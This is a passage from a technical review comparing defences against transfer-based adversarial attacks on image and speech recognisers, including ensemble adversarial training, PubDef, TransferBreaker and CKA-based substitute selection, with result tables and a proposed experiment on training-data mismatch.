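*Ensemble Adversarial Training* addresses the distorted gradients that, as described earlier, can result when a network trains on its own one-step examples. Tramèr and colleagues therefore take some of the examples from models that the training can't affect:

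1. Choose two or three pretrained models and keep their weights fixed.
2. For each batch, pick a model at random from the fixed ones and the one in training.
3. Alter half of the images in the batch with a one-step attack on that model. The attack resembles FGSM but pushes each image towards the class that the model considers least likely.
4. Update the model in training on the whole batch, with the correct labels.

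The assumed attacker can't see the target's weights or query it, and builds adversarial examples on a model that the developer did not use. To imitate this, three other networks were kept out of the training and used to make 20 transfer attacks, with perturbations of up to 16/256. The table gives error rates on ImageNet. The last column is the error under whichever of the 20 attacks worked best.

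| Network | Source of training examples | No attack | One-step white-box attack | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | none | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | itself and two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | itself and three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | none | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
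| Inception ResNet v2 | itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | itself and two fixed models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Two fixed models cut the error under the strongest transfer attack by about 7 points on each network. Adding a third cut the error by only 0.6 points more and made the one-step white-box attack much more effective, because the network then trained on fewer adversarial examples generated from itself. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from generating examples separately from the model being trained, and that variety among the fixed models adds little. In DODEM, a second substitute also added little.

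With two fixed models, ensemble training needs newly computed examples for only a third of the batches. But training took longer. Inception v3 took 280 epochs, compared with 187 for the version trained on its own examples. Ensemble training also offers little protection against a stronger white-box attack. A two-step attack produced a 58.3% error rate on the Inception v3 trained on its own examples, and error rates were similar with ensemble training.

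The Inception ResNet was entered in a 2017 competition in which entrants submitted attacks without seeing the defences. It finished first of 70 in the opening round, with 95.3% accuracy on the altered images. The researchers then released it, and most of the final defences built on it. One of these, which perturbed each image at random before classifying it, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack, including some aimed directly at the released network. The overall winner averaged 95.3% accuracy but fell to 11.8% against some attacks.

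These results are weak evidence about the transfer attacks that researchers use now. In the original tests, one-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones. *PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) lists later methods that improve the transfer of iterative attacks, for example by adding momentum or by computing gradients on altered copies of the image. It also describes two defences, DVERGE and TRS, that withstood transfer attacks better than ensemble adversarial training did. Both train a group of networks together to have different weaknesses.

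The three networks that Tramèr and colleagues held out of adversarial training were trained on ImageNet, as were the targets. Their tests therefore show protection against attacks from unfamiliar architectures. Neither the tests nor the bound they derived establishes whether that protection holds when the attacker's substitute was trained on different data.

### Training against public models

Sitawarin and colleagues assume an attacker who downloads public models for the target's task and runs known attacks on them. The attacker doesn't have the target's weights or training data, can't train or fine-tune a model (perhaps because no suitable dataset is public), and can't send the target many trial inputs. The developer relies on other measures, such as query limits, to stop more capable attackers.

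With $s$ public models and $a$ attack methods, the attacker can choose from $s \times a$ pairs. Sitawarin and colleagues treat this choice as a game in which the developer's score is the target's accuracy, which the attacker tries to minimize.

In a simple version, the developer trains one target against each pair and picks one of the targets at random. Suppose there are two public models and two targets, and each target has 95% accuracy against attacks from the public model it was trained against and 50% against attacks from the other. If the developer always used the same target, the attacker would use the other public model and reduce accuracy to 50%. Choosing between the targets with equal probability gives an average accuracy of 72.5%, whichever public model the attacker uses. With four real public models and PGD, the best mixture of targets gave 73.0%.

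The developer does better by training a single target on all the attacks together. In the same four-model test this gave between 90.4% and 96.3% accuracy, depending on the attack. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{s a} \pi_i \, L(\theta, x'_i, y) \Big]$$

where $x'_i$ is the adversarial example from pair $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the weight on that pair. The weights add up to 1. The first term keeps accuracy on clean images high, and the sum covers the attacks. Because none of the $x'_i$ depends on $\theta$, this is fixed-substitute retraining.

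Sitawarin and colleagues tried several ways to set the weights, including one that always trains on the pair that currently does the most damage. This resembles min-max training but takes the maximum over a short list of ready-made perturbations instead of all perturbations within the budget. On CIFAR-10, picking a pair at random for each update worked about as well as the best alternative.

#### One public model per training method

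The choice of public models mattered much more than the weights. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted the models into four groups by training method: normal, adversarial with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, adversarial with an $\ell_2$ budget, and training to resist corruption such as blur and noise. They trained PubDef against one model from each group, using only PGD. They found no suitable $\ell_2$ models for ImageNet or for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, so they used the other three groups for those datasets.

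Leaving out the corruption-resistant model lowered adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 31.7 points, and leaving out the $\ell_2$ model lowered it by 28.5. The drops for the other two models were 8.0 and 5.2 points. Training on 8, 12 or all 24 public models added only about 1 point, and clean accuracy fell by about as much. These results fit the finding of Li, Wang and colleagues that adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks trained in different ways, and suggest that a developer gains more from covering the distinct kinds of substitute than from collecting many of one kind. Nobody has run the equivalent test for data, which would hold the training method fixed and use one substitute trained on each dataset.

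The choice of model within each group also mattered. Choosing one at random from each group gave an average adversarial accuracy of 77.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.6% for the models that Sitawarin and colleagues selected. Choosing four models without regard to group gave an average of 62.9%, lower than min-max training achieved.

#### Results and their limits

To test the targets, they combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods and recorded accuracy under the strongest of the 264 resulting attacks. For each architecture, they compared PubDef with the most robust public model, which had always undergone a form of min-max training.

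| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | min-max | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | min-max | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | min-max | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

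PubDef lost far less clean accuracy than min-max training did. It also remained robust to attacks it had not trained on. Its adversarial accuracy against the full set of attacks was lower than against the three or four used in training by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet figures may be slightly too favourable, because the selection procedure checks the target against every public model and may swap one in if its attacks do better. It made one swap on each of these two datasets.

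The comparison with min-max training is probably unfair on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, because the min-max models for those datasets are also among the 24 substitutes. Unless Sitawarin and colleagues excluded each model's attack on itself, the min-max models faced a white-box attack while PubDef faced only transfer attacks. A privately trained min-max model would not face that white-box attack. On CIFAR-10 the min-max model isn't among the substitutes, so PubDef's 19.8-point advantage there is the most reliable of the three.

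Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef against few substitutes trained on separate data. They give no count, but the models' names allow an estimate. On each CIFAR list, CLIP seems to be the only one of the 24 models that learned from an entirely separate collection. It was trained on captioned images from the web and used without fine-tuning. The ImageNet list appears to contain no such model. Several other models were trained on the benchmark as well as extra images or a larger pretraining dataset. On CIFAR-10, PubDef's accuracy against attacks from CLIP was at least 88.6%, since that is the minimum over all 264 attacks. But one model provides little evidence, particularly if its attacks were weak.

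The protection also disappears outside the assumed conditions. White-box PGD reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, an attack that used 1,000 queries reduced it to 8.8%, while the min-max model kept 67.3%. Adding random noise to the inputs raised PubDef's accuracy under the query attack to 79.8%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%, which removed most of its advantage over min-max training. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who collects data and trains a private substitute might bypass the defence. DODEM describes this kind of attacker, so PubDef's results don't show whether DODEM's change is needed.

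Training PubDef for $N$ epochs takes about $16T + 0.2NT$, where $T$ is the time for one epoch of min-max training and $16T$ is the time needed to make the adversarial examples, which is done only once. For 50 epochs, PubDef takes about $26T$, compared with $50T$ for min-max training.

Sitawarin and colleagues also tried to reduce gradient alignment directly, by training a target with a loss that penalised both large gradients and gradients similar to those of the public models. This target reached 49.9% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, well below PubDef and min-max training. Training on the attacks themselves worked better than trying to make the target different from the substitutes.

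### Private models built on public ones

Many companies take a public speech recogniser, fine-tune it on their own recordings and keep the result private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who has the public model, which they call the base, but can't query the private one or see its weights. They fine-tuned four public models, including two versions of OpenAI's Whisper, on about 30 hours of speech in each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic.

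The word error rate (WER) measures the damage from an attack. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken, so it can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds enough words. The attacker's noise has about 1/500 of the energy of the speech. Without adversarial training, attacks generated on the base model raised the private models' average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%.

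#### Combining the two procedures

TransferBreaker trains on clean recordings and on two kinds of altered recording, choosing between them at random. For one kind, the developer runs an iterative attack on the base, which stays fixed. This is fixed-substitute retraining with the attacker's most obvious substitute. For the other, the attack uses the gradients of both the base and the private model in its current state. At step $j$ of $n$, it adds the following direction to its momentum:

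$$\Big(1 - \frac{j}{2n}\Big)\frac{g_b}{\lVert g_b \rVert_1} + \frac{j}{2n}\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert_1}$$

Here $g_b$ is the base model's gradient and $g_t$ is the private model's. Over the ten steps used in training, the private model's share rises from 5% to 50%. This is meant to find perturbations that harm both models, since only those can transfer. The resulting examples change as the private model changes, so this part borrows from min-max training.

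The full loss for a recording $x$ with transcript $y$ is

$$L(\theta_t, x, y) + 4\,L(\theta_t, x+\delta, y) + \frac{2.5}{d}\,\lVert h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x) \rVert_2^2$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $h_b$ and $h_t$ are the internal representations of the base and the private model, each a list of $d$ numbers. The last term penalises the private model if it represents the altered recording differently from how the base represents the clean one.

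Nafez and colleagues compared TransferBreaker with standard adversarial fine-tuning, which is min-max training that starts from a pretrained model. Across 12 combinations of model and language, the average WER under attacks made on the base was 27.8% for TransferBreaker and 42.8% for standard adversarial fine-tuning. TransferBreaker also did slightly better on clean speech, at 18.9% compared with 20.3%.

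Nafez and colleagues then tested an adaptive attacker who knows the training procedure. This attacker starts from the same base, applies TransferBreaker to other recordings and attacks the resulting substitute. The private models were trained on Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers, and the substitutes on audiobooks. The next table averages the six Polish and Portuguese settings in which they ran both attacks, so its figures for attacks on the base differ from the averages over 12 settings. The figures are WERs, so lower is better for the developer.

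| Fine-tuning | No attack | Attack made on the base | Attack made on the adaptive attacker's substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.9% | 91.4% | not reported |
| On attacks made on the base only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| Standard adversarial | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| TransferBreaker | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Training only on attacks made on the base protected best against those attacks and worst against the adaptive attacker. The earlier three-pixel example illustrated this weakness of fixed-substitute retraining with invented numbers.

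The results also limit the argument that min-max training makes the attacker's substitute irrelevant. The bound still holds, but it was far too loose to be useful, since a white-box attack on the standard adversarially trained models gave WERs between 54.1% and 61.6%. When min-max training leaves the loss this high, a developer who can predict the attacker's substitute gains a lot by training against it directly.

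TransferBreaker outperformed standard training by only 1.9 points under the adaptive attack. Nafez and colleagues report no error bars, because repeating the training would have taken too much computation, so this difference could be due to chance. TransferBreaker takes about 1.8 times as long per epoch as standard adversarial fine-tuning. For one version of Whisper on a single graphics card, an epoch took 5.20 hours, compared with 2.91 for standard adversarial fine-tuning and 0.42 for ordinary fine-tuning.

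#### The same-data substitute

Nafez and colleagues also tested an attacker whose substitute was trained on the target's own training recordings and differed from the target only in its random seed. The table compares this attacker with the others in the four settings the team tested, all with TransferBreaker targets. A higher WER means a stronger attack.

| Model attacked to make the examples | Polish, Whisper | Polish, wav2vec 2.0 | Portuguese, Whisper | Portuguese, wav2vec 2.0 |
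|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public base | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| Substitute trained on audiobooks | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| Substitute trained on the target's data | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| The target itself | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

Access to the target's training recordings added 4.4 or 4.5 points in every setting, and access to its weights added another 7.6 to 9.3. The data mismatch therefore explains about a third of the gap between the audiobook attacker and a white-box attacker. All the attacked recordings came from Common Voice, which rules out the input shift that complicated the studies in the last section.

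The direction contradicts DODEM's result on FD002, since the same-data substitute did more damage than the mismatched one in all four settings. But the increase is surprisingly regular for single training runs, so its exact size needs confirmation. It also reflects only a mismatch in the fine-tuning data, because every substitute started from the target's base and so shared its weights and all of its pretraining data. An attacker who had to start from a different public model might lose much more.

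This is the closest available test to the one DODEM needed, but it varies only the attacker's data. Nafez and colleagues did not train any target on examples from the audiobook substitutes.

### Widening the developer's own data

A developer can also leave the procedure alone and change the data it uses. With inputs from several collections, $\mathcal{D}_1, \dots, \mathcal{D}_K$, min-max training becomes

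$$\min_\theta \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_k} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

where the weight $w_k$ sets how much each collection counts. The extra data could be more examples of the same kind, images from a generative model, or inputs from other cameras, vehicles or hospitals. As before, the developer doesn't have to guess what the attacker has. The change addresses two of the weak premises of the min-max argument, that robustness carries over to inputs outside the training set and that the attacked inputs resemble the developer's data. It suits the deepfake detectors of Serrano and colleagues, for example, where training on attacks from several substitutes helped much less on an unfamiliar dataset.

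Adding data from a second source may not make a model harder to attack unless the training is adversarial. Suppose the developer of the digit model adds images from the second scanner but uses ordinary training. The model may learn to use that scanner's specks as well as the first one's grey edge, and an attacker whose substitute relies on specks can then do more damage than before. The deepfake experiments of Mamede and colleagues are consistent with this. They used no adversarial training, and training on all four types of fake did not make detectors harder to attack. Min-max training would penalise reliance on both the edge and the specks, because both are easy to disturb.

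More data without adversarial training also did little to protect speech recognition. When Nafez and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech, the word error rate under attacks made on the base model fell by only 4 or 5 points, to about 82%.

Developers of robust image models already use extra data. Several hardened models on PubDef's CIFAR lists have names that indicate additional or generated images. But none of the studies covered here compares min-max training on one dataset with min-max training on several when the attacker's substitute is trained on yet another. Theory predicts that the extra data will help against such a substitute, but these studies haven't tested it. Generated images may also add less than the same number of real images, since Oliynyk and colleagues found that substitutes learned much less from generated images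 than from real ones.

The main drawback of adding recordings is the extra computing time. In the timings above, an epoch of standard adversarial fine-tuning took about seven times as long as an ordinary one, and the same ratio applies to each added recording. New collections also need correct labels and the same definition of each class.

### Choosing test substitutes by similarity

A developer who can't predict the attacker's data could at least test the finished model against varied substitutes. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that testing every possible substitute is infeasible and propose choosing a few by their measured similarity to the target. They use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks respond to the same inputs. For each network, the developer makes a table of how similar its internal responses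 are for every pair of inputs. If $K$ is the table for the target and $M$ the one for a substitute, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, M) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, M)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(M, M)}}$$

where HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is a measure of how strongly two such tables are related. The result lies between 0 and 1. Two networks can score highly even if their layers have different sizes, provided that they treat the same inputs as alike.

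Cox and Bunzel recommend using more than two substitutes, and preferably at least five. At least one should have a CKA of about 0.55 or more with the target, and at least one about 0.35 or less. Similar substitutes should share many of the target's weaknesses, while dissimilar ones may reveal others. The developer then uses regression to estimate the risk from untested substitutes. Cox and Bunzel assume the attacker could be anyone who builds a transfer attack, whatever the source of the substitute.

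The proposal includes no experiments and relies on earlier work. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared many convolutional networks and found moderate similarity between architectures, and large differences in how well some attacks transferred. The suggested thresholds are based on the paper's range of similarity scores, with most pairs between 0.32 and 0.57. The thresholds therefore reflect differences in architecture, and we don't know how much a change of training data would affect the score.

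CKA also measures responses to inputs, whereas transfer depends on gradients. The developer has the target's weights, so they can directly calculate the gradient alignment measure used by Demontis and colleagues for each substitute and test input. This would be a more natural way to choose substitutes, although it describes only the region close to each input. Both measures take little compute compared with training the substitutes. The developer would still need to include several kinds of data, because a substitute with low similarity may be a poor model whose attacks would fail against any target.

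### Matching changes to failures

The changes address different failures, so a developer needs to know which failure they have before choosing one.

| Change | Failure it addresses | Attacker it assumes | Test with substitutes trained on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble adversarial training | One-step training distorts the target's gradient and leaves it open to transfer | Has an unfamiliar model and no queries | None; the test substitutes differed in architecture |
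| PubDef | Min-max training costs too much clean accuracy when the main threat is public models | Downloads public models but can't train one | Apparently one of 24 substitutes on each CIFAR dataset, none on ImageNet |
| TransferBreaker | A private model inherits the weaknesses of its public base | Has the base, and may fine-tune it on other data | Yes, but every substitute shared the target's base |
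| Min-max training on wider data | Robustness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar inputs | Anyone who stays within the budget | None |
| Test substitutes chosen by similarity | Tests with one kind of substitute miss weaknesses | Has an unknown substitute | None |

None of these studies makes the comparison that DODEM left out, between retraining on examples from same-data substitutes and from mismatched ones.

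### The missing experiment

The experiment requires three separately collected datasets for the same task. The developer trains the targets on dataset A and the mismatched substitutes used for retraining on dataset B. Only the attacker uses dataset C. Without C, a target retrained on examples from B substitutes could do well just because the attacker used B too. The Bing and Google photographs in the DUMB experiments could serve as A and B if someone added a third source for C.

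All the targets should start from the same weights and see the same clean images from A. Apart from the ordinary target, they should also train on the same number of altered images, with the same budget:

| Target | Source of the adversarial training examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | none |
| Same-data retraining | two fixed substitutes trained on A |
| Other-data retraining | two fixed substitutes trained on B |
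| Mixed retraining | one fixed substitute trained on A and one on B |
| Min-max | the target itself, recomputed for every batch |

Using two substitutes in each kind of retraining prevents the mixed version from performing better only because it has more substitutes. In DODEM, the effect of the substitute may be confounded with the effect of training only on altered examples. Keeping clean images in every batch avoids this problem.

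The attackers' substitutes should cover every kind of data mismatch: the exact images in A, a fresh sample from the same collection, collections B and C, images from another domain, and synthetic images labelled by the target. Labelling the synthetic images requires querying the target, so those results belong in a separate column. For each kind of data, the attacker should train one substitute normally and another with the same defence as the target. The second is the adaptive attacker of Nafez and colleagues. It matters because hardened substitutes did much better against hardened targets in tests by Djilani and colleagues.

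Every attack should alter the same test images, drawn from A to avoid input shift. The score should count only images that every target classifies correctly before the attack. The attacks should continue past the substitute's decision boundary, since stopping there made transfer look much weaker in the forensics experiments. Testing random noise of the same size would show how much of the damage does not depend on the substitute. Running a new white-box attack on each target after training would show how much weakness an attacker with a better substitute could still exploit.

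Let $E_r(s)$ be the attack success rate against a target with training method $r$ when the attacker's substitute learned from data $s$. DODEM's proposal predicts that

$$E_{\text{same}}(C) - E_{\text{other}}(C) > 0$$

which means that retraining on mismatched examples protects better against an attacker with different data from a collection the developer has never seen. If the difference is positive for B but not for C, the target has learned to resist substitutes trained on B and little more. The same calculation with A shows what the developer gives up against an insider or someone who has stolen the data. Comparing $E_{\text{mixed}}$ with both would show whether the developer has to choose between them. The min-max target should then face the same attackers, with its clean accuracy reported beside the others', because a redesign of fixed-substitute retraining has little point if min-max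 training already does better at an acceptable cost.

The three collections should take turns as A, B and C, so that an unusually easy or difficult one doesn't determine the result. The differences may be only a few points, as they were for TransferBreaker, so each target needs several random seeds. With five seeds, the design requires 75 targets, fewer than a third of the 240 that Marchiori and colleagues trained for each of their tasks. A smaller version could start from DODEM's engine data by retraining the same targets on examples from the same-data CNN and attacking every retrained model with newly computed examples.
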